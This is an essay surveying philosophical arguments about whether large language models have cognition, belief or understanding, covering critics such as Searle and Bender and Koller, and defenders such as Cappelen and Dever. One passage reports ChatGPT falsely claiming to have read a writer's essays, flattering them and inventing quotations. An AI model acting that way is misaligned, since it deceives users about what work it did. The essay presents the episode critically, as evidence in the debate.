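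However, they concede that the mechanical explanation is sometimes the better one. Language models can produce vivid reports of conscious experience, but their training text is full of such reports, so nobody needs to suppose that the model has experiences to explain what it writes. Presumably arithmetic is different because a system can repeat talk of pain without being in pain, but cannot get many new sums right without doing something like arithmetic. Facts about training can therefore count against some mental states, but the critic has to argue the case for each one.

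### "It's just a machine"

A second kind of Justaism holds that attributing cognition to machines is always a mistake. Its strongest form treats cognition as human by definition, a position Hussain and colleagues call logically valid but "unproductively restrictive". They draw a comparison with the study of animals, where researchers found it useful to extend words such as "self-awareness" beyond humans.

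A more moderate critic allows that a machine could have cognition in principle but demands very strong evidence, because people have been too generous before. Some users of ELIZA, for example, felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also have the opposite bias, anthropocentrism, and regard their own abilities as too special to share. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people preferred human advisers to algorithms that performed equally well or better. This evidence is indirect, since someone can distrust a machine's advice without having a view on whether it thinks. The existence of both biases does not settle how much evidence to demand, but it is a reason to decide on the standard before seeing which system meets it.

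"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues more specifically that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might have learned to represent people's states of mind anyway, particularly when developers trained it on human ratings, and that nobody has shown that understanding requires a history of sharing thoughts with a listener. They are right that the argument is incomplete, but its gaps are not evidence that models have communicative intent or understanding.

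Hussain and colleagues end with three principles:

- **Modesty.** People have repeatedly exaggerated how special humans are, and they still know little about how human cognition works.
- **Consistency.** Critics should apply the same standards to people and models. Anyone who reduces a model to its training objective should explain why the same reduction would not apply to humans, and anyone who dismisses a model for a silly error should remember how many fallacies and illusions people fall for.
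- **Empirical benchmarks.** Researchers should use clear, consistent tests that allow direct comparison between the cognitive capacities of humans and models.

### Errors that people make too

Consistency matters most when a model fails at something easy. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a pattern of argument they call the robustness strategy. If a model passes the usual version of a test but fails a slightly altered one, critics conclude that it probably lacks the capacity that seemed to explain its success. Similarly, a teacher may suspect that a pupil memorised the answers if the pupil does well on that teacher's arithmetic tests but only guesses on other teachers' tests.

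In one old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models gave this answer even when someone rewrote the riddle so that the mother died. One user took this to show that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation".

But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although it was Noah's ark. Psychologists conclude that a familiar question can trigger a familiar answer before people check the details, not that these people cannot reason. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the model's mistake may have the same explanation.

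The comparison shows that someone who can reason can still make such an error. It offers less support for the view that the model was reasoning on other occasions. Everyone accepts that people reason, so a slip about Moses looks like a lapse in an ability they have, but the two sides disagree about whether the model has that ability at all.

Keller and Eisenmann describe an example that is harder to interpret. In a standard test of theory of mind, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what the finder believes is inside. GPT-3.5 passed. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the finder could see the popcorn, and the model failed to account for this. Ullman concluded that language models probably do not have theory of mind. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what the changed details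 implied, for example that a person can see what is in a transparent bag.

The model may have lacked theory of mind, or it may only have failed to work out that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is inside. Which explanation is right depends on whether knowing what people can see is part of theory of mind or separate background knowledge. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. A very detailed account of belief, for instance, would require a believer to feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against the belief, as humans typically do, while a very loose account would count a chess computer as having beliefs.

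They present this as a difficulty for critics of LLM mentality, whom they accuse of repeatedly begging the question. The accusation fits a critic who assumes that thought requires a body or a certain history. It is less fair to Ullman, who drew a fallible conclusion from an experiment. The specificity problem affects both sides, because anyone who wants to count the original popcorn test as a success for the model also has to say what theory of mind includes.

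### Starting from what the models do

Cappelen and Dever rebut critics and also make their own argument, which has two premises. The first is that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes. The second is that mental features come in a network, so having one is good evidence of having others. They argue that anything that reliably answers varied questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose answers and actions to suit its goals can reason.

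From these premises they infer what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They leave out consciousness. They treat answering questions as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in, just as finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence that he is the killer. Jones could conceivably be innocent, but that possibility alone is not a reason to doubt that he did it. Similarly, they argue, imagining a machine that talks sensibly without understanding shows only that the evidence could mislead, which everyone already accepted.

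Cappelen and Dever think it is almost always a mistake to start with a theory of understanding and then check whether a language model fits it. They call this procedure, which most philosophers would follow, "The Reverse". Biologists find frogs and study them before they have a theory of what makes something a frog, and such theories are controversial even when they come. People find out whether someone speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on the grammar of Mandarin or philosophers on the nature of language. Anyone can see that a humanoid robot walks, and can learn from it that walking does not require muscles.

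They also refuse to start from the computations inside the model. People explained human behaviour by beliefs and intentions long before anyone knew much about the brain, and economists and sociologists still do. A general rule against explaining behaviour this way without knowing the underlying mechanism would therefore exclude most of the social sciences. Anyone who applies the rule only to machines has to explain why. It is also much harder to draw conclusions about belief from matrix multiplications than from the observation that a system gives good answers.

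These are good reasons not to require a theory first, but the examples, like the dogs that children recognise without a definition, are easier cases than a language model. Walking is visible, so there is little left to discover once the robot has crossed the room. Nora's fluent Mandarin is excellent evidence because she is human and everyone knows how humans come to speak fluently. Observation can mislead even with familiar things. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that kelp looks like a plant, but biologists have found that it is not one.

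Cappelen and Dever answer that people are extraordinarily good at detecting minds. They put the success rate at well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a neighbour for a mindless object or a refrigerator for a thinker. But that rate comes from familiar cases and may not hold for language models, just as a doctor who can always tell a healthy patient from a dead one may still be unreliable at diagnosing a rare disease.

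They also consider whether starting from "ChatGPT understands questions" begs the question. They accept that evidence can be too close to the conclusion to persuade anyone who doubts it. For example, one should not cite sightings of the Loch Ness monster to convince a sceptic that it exists. They reply that no starting point will persuade everyone, and that theirs is at least the natural reaction of people without a theory to defend. This may justify their confidence in their own view, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that models understand anything, because "it understood my question" assumes what that person doubts.

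### What a plain observer can see

A conversation from 2025 shows how such observations can go wrong. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT wrote that it would judge them by reading them, as an editor would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece". When she grew suspicious and asked whether it was really reading her work, it replied that it was reading every word and quoted lines it said it liked. Guinzburg had not written those lines, and ChatGPT had not retrieved any of the essays.

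Cappelen and Dever include reading over a user's work among the plain observations that support their argument. For a while, Guinzburg's conversation looked just like one in which a system had read her work. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that she found the error in the same conversation, without a theory of reading, and that they never claimed observation was infallible. But she found it by comparing the quotations with her own essays, and there is no such document for checking the claim that a model understood a question.

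Another possibility is that people do not mean such remarks literally. Cappelen and Dever test this by imagining how a speaker would respond to a challenge. Someone who says the refrigerator is angry today will take it back when asked whether refrigerators get angry, but someone who says ChatGPT found the error in their code will insist that it did and point to the line. The test seems too easy to pass. A doctor who is asked whether a blood test really found an infection will also say yes and show the result, although nobody thinks a blood test has a mind. Stone and Stojnić note that people regularly describe mechanical processes in this way.

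Stone and Stojnić also offer a different account of why a chatbot's answers make sense. They argue that words get their meaning from conventions and the history of their use, and that a chatbot's words can inherit this meaning even if the chatbot has no mind. Suppose a doctor points at a hospital room, looks at his watch and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that the patients have swapped rooms and his watch has stopped. The nurse follows the instruction and gives the wrong patient her medication at the wrong time, because the doctor's words meant something he did not intend. On this account, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would be a true English sentence when Claude produces it, whether or not Claude intends anything.

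If this is right, "Claude answered my question" can mean that Claude produced a sentence that answers the question, which nobody disputes. It can also mean that Claude, as a speaker, told the user something, which would involve an intention. The observation is very strong evidence for the first claim, but attributing the network of mental features to Claude requires the second.

Cappelen and Dever would call someone who stops at the first claim an atomist. They argue against atomists by pointing out that teachers use correct answers to find out what pupils know. If correct answers were not evidence of knowledge in Claude's case, they argue, its continued success would look like a fluke, and people would have no reason to rely on it. But a railway departure board gives correct answers every day without knowing anything, and passengers have good reason to rely on it.

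Cappelen and Dever say that the answers must be varied, and a departure board answers only one kind of question. Claude can explain why the train is late, suggest another route and draft a complaint. The more it can do, the less it resembles a departure board and the stronger the case that it has knowledge. But deciding how much variety is enough means starting to define knowledge.

Stone and Stojnić also complain that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what intentions could be if ChatGPT has them. On a standard philosophical account, a speaker intends to change what the hearer thinks, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. But nothing guarantees that training on human ratings favours expressing one particular thought over another.

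Cappelen and Dever have a general method for dealing with such objections. Suppose there is strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, but a sceptic says Smith cannot be the murderer because he does not own a gun. If nobody has searched Smith's house, we should conclude that he probably does own one. Similarly, if answering requires intentions, and Claude clearly answers, then Claude has intentions. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether the claim that Claude answers has better support than the claim that it lacks intentions. Claude's sentences are clearly answers, but whether it answers in the sense that requires intentions is about as uncertain as whether it has intentions.

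### A lean kind of belief

Grzankowski and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. They call their view modest inflationism because it accepts attributing some mental states to language models but not others. They think the widespread habit of describing the models as knowing and wanting things deserves some weight, and that a scientific theory should have a good reason to depart from it. But they give the habit weight only for mental states that require little of the system, which may include belief, desire and knowledge. Consciousness probably is not one of these, since many theorists think it requires a highly integrated mind with emotional sensitivity and self-awareness.

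Grzankowski and colleagues take their main example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On his account, someone believes that it is raining if they have an internal state with the content that it is raining, and that state has the typical effects of a belief, such as making a person who wants to stay dry take an umbrella. Grzankowski and colleagues call such a state an F-belief. They argue that if a language model has F-beliefs, people may say that it has beliefs, provided they make clear that they mean this lean kind.

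They raise the objection that Fodor's account of human belief may be false, and that it is not very interesting if a model meets the conditions of a false theory. If the claim is only that the model has F-beliefs, it is true by definition once the model meets those conditions. They reply that F-belief is more than an arbitrary list of conditions. Even if human belief involves more, such as feelings or self-awareness, they argue that "F-belief" refers to a simpler state that is real and "genuinely mental".

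This reply keeps the view from being trivial but makes it depend on what counts as mental. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating. Anyone who accepts F-belief but rejects thermostat-belief needs a reason, and that reason would be at least part of an account of the mental. The modest view therefore avoids defining cognition only by relying on a definition of belief and an unstated idea of which states are mental.

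A definition of belief at least tells researchers what to look for. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy while a small model, Llama-3-8B, processed them. The statements were unambiguous, so this result may not extend to difficult ones. But it is some evidence that the model contains states related to truth, which F-belief requires. F-belief also requires that those states function as beliefs. To test that, researchers could alter the state that corresponds to "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and see whether the model's travel advice changes as well as its answer to the direct question.

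### Agreed examples in place of a definition

The replies to "it's just a next-token predictor" succeed without a definition because they need only one example on which everyone agrees. The critic relies on a general claim:

*If a system's training objective is simple, the system has no cognition.*

A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a system trained with a simple objective can't have cognition. If evolution counts as that kind of training, humans are a counterexample, because everyone in the dispute grants that humans have cognition, whatever they think cognition is. The reply by Hussain and colleagues therefore works for both Byrne's broad definition and Heyes's conservative sense. If they had adopted one definition, they would have convinced only the people who shared it.

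To show that a language model does have cognition, someone would need a different general claim:

*If a system does such-and-such, it has cognition.*

People who answer questions have cognition, but they also have bodies, childhoods and feelings, so their example does not show whether answering questions is enough for cognition. To show that a model lacks cognition, someone would need a requirement that it fails to meet, and agreed examples do not supply one. They can show that a proposed requirement is too strict, if some person thinks without meeting it. Cappelen and Dever use this method often and well. For example, they reject the suggestion that thinkers must share a "form of life", because people who live very differently from everyone around them can still think.

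Hussain and colleagues say that they use no specific definition of cognition, but some of their claims depend on what cognition is. They use the word as shorthand for "thought", "reasoning" and "understanding", which are different things. They also adopt a "broader conception" that allows for cognition in animals and other information-processing systems, which rules out any definition that restricts it to humans. They add that evidence of human-like cognition in a model is evidence of cognition in general, and they describe language models as arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. But a model can predict human behaviour without having human-like cognition.

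The call for benchmarks raises the same issue more sharply, since somebody has to decide which abilities are cognitive, as with the frameworks for scoring general intelligence. Hussain and colleagues give one example of benchmark work, a 2019 article by the AI researcher François Chollet. Their limitations section cites the same article as an example of efforts to clarify definitions of cognition and related concepts, so the benchmark they recommend comes from the kind of work they chose not to do.

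They have a good defence. Their reply about training objectives doesn't rely on the broader conception and works on any definition that includes humans. They need the broader conception only against people who restrict the word "cognition" to humans, and they admit that this restriction involves no logical error. They recommend benchmarks for future research but don't use them as a premise. They say that a positive case for or against LLM cognition would require choosing between definitions, and that "the jury is still out". They make a good case for their thesis, which is only that nobody should deny cognition to language models merely because of how developers trained them or because they are machines.

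Cappelen and Dever cannot use this defence, since they conclude that the models do have minds. Their best reply is that definitions also depend on examples. If a philosopher proposed a definition of understanding on which Nora, who chats in Mandarin, did not understand it, people would reject the definition and still believe that she did. Cappelen and Dever could argue that a definition that excludes Claude should be rejected for the same reason. But people agree about Nora and disagree about Claude, and a disputed example cannot refute a definition for those who dispute it. The premises that connect answering with knowledge and intention are also partial accounts of what these things are.

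A critic can also avoid the counterexamples by being more specific. For example, a critic might argue that cognition requires a living body, which a language model lacks. The comparison with evolution does not affect this argument, because the critic is no longer relying on the simplicity of next-token prediction. Hussain and colleagues would welcome the change, because the critic has said what the model is missing.

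## Definitions that exclude machines

Critics who specify what a language model lacks mostly name being human, conscious, alive, or in contact with the world that words refer to. Someone who requires any of these for cognition could accept that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and still deny that Claude has cognition.

### Only humans

René Descartes gave the classic version of the view that only humans think. The philosophers Lyon and Keijzer explain in *The Human Stain* that he allowed animals perception but held that thought depends on a special substance that no other living being has. He used this substance to explain how humans can talk, because he believed that no machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", a claim Millière and Buckner quote. Language models now do this routinely. A follower of Descartes can still say that these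 models have no immaterial mind, but has lost the main evidence that talking requires one.

J. S. Kennedy, a professor of animal behaviour, wanted to restrict minds to humans for a different reason: he was worried about anthropomorphism in the study of animals. In 1992 he urged scientists to stop assuming that animals have minds, and suggested that the mind-body problem would be easier to solve if people treated it as exclusively human. Computers were not his concern, but his restriction also excludes language models.

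Beginning with humans makes sense because human cognition is the only example everyone accepts. Lyon and Keijzer call this starting point anthropogenic, and point out that it need not be anthropocentric. Similarly, the Greeks first noticed static electricity in amber, but other materials can also hold a charge.

Some definitions of cognition exclude machines by a single word. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defines cognition as the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information from the environment. *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* quotes this definition, which many researchers in animal cognition use. *On the Chemical Origin of Biological Cognition* gives the same definition with "living things" in place of "animals", and applies it to bacteria. If the word were "systems", the definition would cover a coding agent.

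### Only conscious things

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against computer understanding. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells the person which characters to pass back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand a word of them. A computer following the same rules has nothing that the person lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. But he considered the brain a machine, and thought an artificial machine might also understand if it had the brain's causal powers.

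Around 1990, Searle argued that a state is mental only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious, a condition that the Chinese room argument does not itself impose. He wanted to explain how an unconscious belief differs from everything else that goes on unconsciously in a brain. A sleeping woman is aware of neither her belief that Paris is in France nor the fatty sheaths around her nerve fibres, but only the belief could become conscious. He also wanted to explain how someone can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. In his view, no fact about behaviour or nerve cells settles which of the two a person wants, and the difference depends entirely on how things seem, or could seem, to that person.

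A language model fails this condition if nothing in it is or could become conscious. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) states that most academics think present models are not conscious. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that no testable, non-trivial theory of consciousness could count them as conscious.

Barandiaran and Almendros nevertheless distrust the Chinese room. They estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to summarise a short essay. If Searle took ten seconds over each operation and worked forty hours a week, he would need around 500 million years, or a few million lifetimes, to pass out the first character. Intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not hold at that scale. This is a good reason not to rely on the story alone, although it doesn't show that the room would understand anything.

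Masi (2026), an independent researcher, argues that language models manipulate symbols without truly understanding what they mean. The title of an earlier version, *No Consciousness? No Meaning (and no AGI!)*, makes consciousness a requirement for meaning. Masi also cites the models' trouble with common-sense reasoning and abstract thinking. Relying on this evidence seems unwise, since the models keep improving at both. The argument also doesn't need it, because if meaning requires consciousness, an unconscious system would lack understanding even if it never made a mistake.

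The condition excludes some processes that psychologists usually count as cognition. People cannot become aware of the steps by which they work out the grammar of a sentence or judge depth from the slightly different images in their two eyes. Searle accepted that his condition excluded these processes and said that they were just activity in the brain. Someone who uses the condition to argue that Claude lacks cognition should accept that it also excludes much of what cognitive psychologists study.

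### Only living things

Many biological definitions of cognition include bacteria and exclude chatbots. The people who proposed these definitions were trying to explain something other than conversation, so the result can seem perverse to people who have used a chatbot.

Lyon and Keijzer complain that psychologists have measured cognition against a single species, humans. They prefer to start from what every organism must do to stay alive, which is to take in matter and energy and get rid of waste while its surroundings keep changing. Some things are therefore good for it and others bad, and it must tell them apart and respond. Lyon and Keijzer propose sensorimotor coordination as the minimal form of cognition. A whole organism moves, senses the results and uses them to guide its next movement, in ways that generally help it survive and reproduce.

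A bacterium that swims towards food meets this condition. Lyon and Keijzer distinguish the molecular pathway that controls its swimming from the one that processes its food, so they can call the swimming cognitive but not the digestion. Some other biologically minded theorists equate cognition with life. Lyon and Keijzer add that a signalling mechanism used in bacterial swimming also works inside human neurons, which is a good reason to study bacteria and people together.

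A language model has no body to move and no metabolism for movement to support. But Lyon and Keijzer were not trying to exclude machines, and they say it is "beside the point" whether engineers could build a machine that copied these processes or actually had them.

*Reframing cognition* (2021), by Pamela Lyon, Fred Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin, describes cognition as a toolkit that includes perception, memory, learning, decision making, communication and valence. A coding agent has at least rough counterparts of most of these. Valence is the difficult one, because it means that things are attractive or harmful to the organism itself. An error message matters to a developer who wants the agent to sort invoices, but it is hard to say how it could be bad for the agent.

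*Demarcating cognition* (Keijzer, 2020) discusses AI directly. Keijzer thinks scientists should first choose what to study and then let the concept of cognition change to fit it. Geologists did this with continents, which turned out to move. He would likewise treat bacterial memory as a reason to revise the concept of memory.

He chooses to study cognition in living systems. He argues that machines are a poor starting point because developers tailor them to fit human intuitions about intelligence. They are also built very differently from organisms, in which information processing is tied to metabolism down to the molecules. He considers excluding AI for these reasons but prefers to suspend judgement.

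Barandiaran and Almendros are less hesitant, though they write about agency and not about cognition in general. They use three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues published in 2009, long before ChatGPT:

| Condition | A bacterium swimming towards sugar | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them | People build and maintain it, and its own activity does not keep it in existence |
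| Normativity: sustaining itself makes some things good or bad for it | Sugar keeps it going, and poison damages it | It generates no goals or norms of its own |
| Interactional asymmetry: the system is itself the source of what it does, guided by those norms | It adjusts its swimming to reach the sugar | It fails in part, because it depends on prompts |

Asymmetry distinguishes acting from merely benefiting. When a nurse feeds an unconscious patient, the patient benefits but does not act.

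A coding agent comes closer to meeting this condition than ChatGPT, because its harness keeps it working for hours without a new prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to act. A harness supplies the notes, but it does not give the model anything to lose. Barandiaran and Almendros also think a self-sustaining network of habits, not only metabolism, can ground agency, so a machine might one day meet their conditions without being a cell.

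Enactivists also tie cognition to the activity of a living organism, and Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply this view to language. They reject the assumptions that a language is a complete thing and that data could capture all of it. In their view, language is an activity that requires a body, participation with other people and precariousness, meaning that the speaker has something at stake. For example, a person who apologises badly may lose a friend, a risk that ChatGPT does not face. They conclude that current models are not linguistic agents as humans are, which is a narrower claim than saying that the models have no cognition.

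*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), a more recent enactive paper, makes a similar distinction. It discusses participatory sense-making, in which two or more autonomous agents make sense of something together and the interaction changes each agent's autonomy. A conversation with a chatbot may increase or reduce the user's autonomy, but the model has no autonomy to change. The paper still accepts that the model can be part of a social interaction.

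A robot body would not be enough for some of these writers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which is about feelings, argues that robots lack the vulnerability of organisms, which survive only while matter and energy keep flowing through them. A robot left in a cupboard for a year can work again once someone charges it, but a mouse left there would die. The paper does not restrict experience to biological organisms, however, because other systems might also have to keep producing themselves.

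### Contact with what words refer to

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as marks and sounds, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no useful advice.

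The condition had a purpose apart from language models. Bender and Koller cited evidence that babies pick up the sounds of a foreign language from a person who plays with them, but not from television or radio. The older symbol-grounding problem also concerns how symbols could mean anything to a system that only manipulates them by their form. Drawing on Wittgenstein, Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly argues that a child learns to speak among people who share its world, while a bare language model does not.

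The story of the bear is outdated, since any current chatbot will give sensible advice about sticks. This does not refute Bender and Koller, who could reply that the advice comes from people who have handled sticks and wrote about it. The philosopher Durt develops this reply in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*. He distinguishes the context of human life, in which people use words, from "co-text", the surrounding words. Models have only co-text, but they can compensate remarkably well because people's lives have shaped the patterns in what people write. Durt still denies that this amounts to understanding.

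Engineers have also changed the systems. Barandiaran and Almendros list models that interpret images, use web browsers and programming tools, and control robots. When developers train a model by running its code and rewarding it if the tests pass, it learns from what the code does as well as how it looks. These models no longer learn from form alone, so the 2020 argument does not apply to them as it stands. A critic who still thinks they lack meaning has to say what kind of contact with the world beyond text would be enough.

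Human speakers evidently need contact with some of the things they talk about, but not all of them. Most people who can talk sensibly about Napoleon, for example, have only read or heard about him. Nobody has established how much contact a machine would need.

### When an exclusion begs the question

Suppose a woman defines cognition as something only living things do, and concludes that Claude has none. Her argument is valid, but a friend who thinks Claude has cognition will reject the definition. If her only reason for it is that it excludes machines, she has assumed her conclusion. If the definition also explains something about bacteria, birds or people, her friend has a reason unrelated to Claude to accept it.

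People who want a broader definition can make the same mistake. Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, discusses an argument for extending cognition to all living things that presupposes humans are not the standard. Gough points out that this begs the question against people who define cognition by the human case.

A condition added to a definition of cognition only after machines had met the earlier ones is reasonably suspect, but it can still be sound, and being older does not guarantee that a condition is useful. In 2006, after the discovery of Eris beyond Pluto, astronomers decided that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The new condition excluded both Eris and Pluto, but it marks a real difference between bodies that dominate their orbits and bodies that do not.

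A better check is to imagine that nobody had ever built a computer and ask what a definition would lose without the disputed condition.

Replacing "animals" with "systems" would barely change Shettleworth's definition. The word reflects what she studies and isn't a reason to deny cognition to machines. Dropping Kennedy's restriction to humans would remove a safeguard against careless claims about animals. But "human" names a species and doesn't explain what makes human processing cognition. Descartes did offer an explanation, but language models have badly weakened it. Keeping the restriction without the explanation just assumes that machines lack cognition. People who only want to mark the difference between humans and machines can write "human-like understanding", as *Six misconceptions about large language models* does, without implying that only humans understand.

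If Searle dropped the consciousness condition, he would lose his account of what makes the sleeping woman's belief mental, so the condition passes the check. Someone can also hold it without belittling machines. Gough imagines a theorist who reserves cognition for conscious systems but is greatly impressed by what bacteria can do. But applying the condition selectively begs the question. If a psychologist calls unconscious grammatical processing cognitive in a person, but dismisses similar processing in a language model because the model is not conscious, she needs another reason for the difference.

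The biological conditions are the most clearly justified, because without them it would be hard to explain why sugar matters to a bacterium. But explaining why living things need cognition doesn't show that nothing else could have it. Only living things played chess until computers did, which didn't mean that chess required life. Lyon and Keijzer set the question of machines aside, so quoting their definition to prove that Claude has no cognition would misuse it.

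*Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that cognition is fundamentally not computational, because organisms pick out what is relevant to their own goals and no algorithm can fully capture how they do it. Tom Froese, an enactive cognitive scientist, thinks such claims were persuasive in large part because earlier AI had failed. For decades computers lacked common sense, and their lack of a living body seemed to explain why. Froese co-wrote *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* with Durt and Fuchs in 2023, but in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* he writes that language models have overcome the common-sense problem in practice. He argues that his colleagues must now accept either that the models make sense of things without being alive, or that a system can be good at language without making sense of anything. He accepts the first option, partly because the second threatens the enactive claim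 that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience.

The alternative seems less of a problem for enactivists than Froese suggests. Birds fly by flapping even though aeroplanes don't. Likewise, people's command of language could depend on their lived experience even if a machine can match it another way. But an enactivist who accepts this can no longer cite bad conversation as evidence that a machine lacks sense-making, and has to look for other evidence, such as whether anything can go well or badly for the machine itself.

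The grounding condition also passes, because it helps explain why babies learn from people but not from the radio. Unlike the others, it is a condition engineers can try to meet, and they have at least begun to with cameras, tools and robots. A critic who replies that images do not count because the model does not experience them has changed the condition from grounding to consciousness, and should defend that instead. The reply begs the question only if the critic asks for a new kind of contact with the world whenever engineers supply the last one, and cannot say what the new kind contributes when a child learns to talk.

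## Definitions that include machines and keep them distinct from humans

A definition of cognition that a machine could meet can be so loose that nearly everything meets it. It can also mislead people into assuming that anything that meets it works like a human mind.

### Information processing and the thermostat

Byrne defines cognition broadly, as information processing. In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) define animal cognition in much the same way and include even simple processing. Critics object that such definitions include thermostats, although how a thermostat works can be explained without psychology.

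One reply is to accept that a thermostat has some cognition. Mass is a useful concept even though both a pebble and Jupiter have it, because physicists can measure how much each has. But cognition has no agreed unit, so saying that a thermostat has a little and Claude has a lot isn't much of a finding.

Another reply is to add conditions. *Modes of Cognition*, by the literary critic Hayles, lists five: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She wants to exclude devices that work only by automatic feedback. She also excludes the frogs in Eduard Pflüger's 1853 experiment. Pflüger removed their brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. A frog would still try to wipe the paper away with one leg, and if he cut that leg off, it used the other. Hayles considers this response automatic, though switching legs seems a little flexible.

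In her view, language models meet the five conditions, although they sense only a "conceptual environment" made from human texts. She reserves "thinking" for conscious, abstract human thought, so on her account a model has cognition but does not think. Her case is weakest on learning, because a model learns during training but its weights usually stay the same while people use it. The conditions may also admit some thermostats, such as those that learn when a household gets up and turn on the heating beforehand, which is at least a modest form of anticipation.

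### Eight properties from animal experiments

Buckner (2015), in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, started from the tests that scientists already use. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have to decide whether a behaviour is cognitive whenever they design an experiment. Buckner collected eight properties that they look for, all of them forms of flexibility:

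| Property | What it allows an animal to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitivity | Respond to one signal differently in different situations | On hearing a recorded eagle alarm, vervet monkeys in treetops run out of the tree, while those in bushes hide deeper |
| Speed | Solve new problems quickly | Monkeys that get many puzzles with the same logic make fewer and fewer errors on each new one |
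| Class formation | Sort things by membership of a category and not only by how similar they look | Pigeons that have seen many triangles respond much less to shapes that lack a triangle's main features |
| Abstract learning | Learn relations between things | Pigeons that can tell six identical icons from a set with an odd one out can also do it with new icons |
| Multi-modality | Combine different senses | A horse looks longer when a familiar horse walks out of sight and another horse's call comes from that direction |
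| Inhibition | Stop a learned response that no longer works | An animal learns which of two options brings food, and then the experimenter swaps them |
| Monotonic integration | Put things in order along a scale | An animal works out the order of five items from pairs of neighbours |
| Expectation | Predict what will happen and notice when it doesn't | Rooks look longer at a picture of a container floating above a platform than at one of it resting there |

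In the test of ordering, an experimenter shows an animal four pairs of items equally often and rewards it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The animal then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. Choosing B brought food when it was paired with C but not with A, and choosing D brought food when it was paired with E but not with C, so each was rewarded half the time. An animal that goes by past rewards has no reason to prefer either, but one that has put the five items in order will choose B.

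No single property is necessary for cognition, because Buckner treats it as what the philosopher Richard Boyd calls a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because a shared mechanism produces them. Metals, for example, tend to be shiny, dense, solid at room temperature and good at conducting electricity. Mercury is liquid at room temperature but is still a metal, because the arrangement of its outer electrons explains its properties in the same way as those of other metals. Similarly, an animal that cannot combine its senses could still have cognition if the right kind of mechanism gave it most of the other properties. Some tasks also give a property no chance to appear, such as the ability to put things in order when there is nothing to order.

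One property is not enough to define cognition. Animals can quickly learn to avoid a food that made them sick, but this learning works for only a narrow range of cues, and they cannot quickly suppress it.

Because it requires a shared mechanism, this definition is not another operational one. A machine might pass all eight tests using eight unrelated tricks, and Buckner thinks a theory of cognition must describe how a system does things as well as what it can do. He suggests that in mammals the mechanism might involve the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, or a pattern of connections spread across the brain. He sees nothing magic about brains and allows that an artificial system could have the right kind of flexibility.

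It is less certain that the properties really cluster. Buckner cites a review that found correlations across bird and mammal species between tool use, innovation, imitation and the ability to reverse a learned choice, but he calls the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Bräuer and colleagues think psychologists expect skills to go together in other animals because those skills go together in humans. Chimpanzees seem to track others' false beliefs, yet apes mostly fail to find hidden food by following a human's pointing finger, which domesticated animals can do. This is a problem for anyone who ranks species by general cleverness, but less so for Buckner. His cluster consists of broad forms of flexibility, and apes may ignore a pointing finger because wild apes rarely tell one another where food is.

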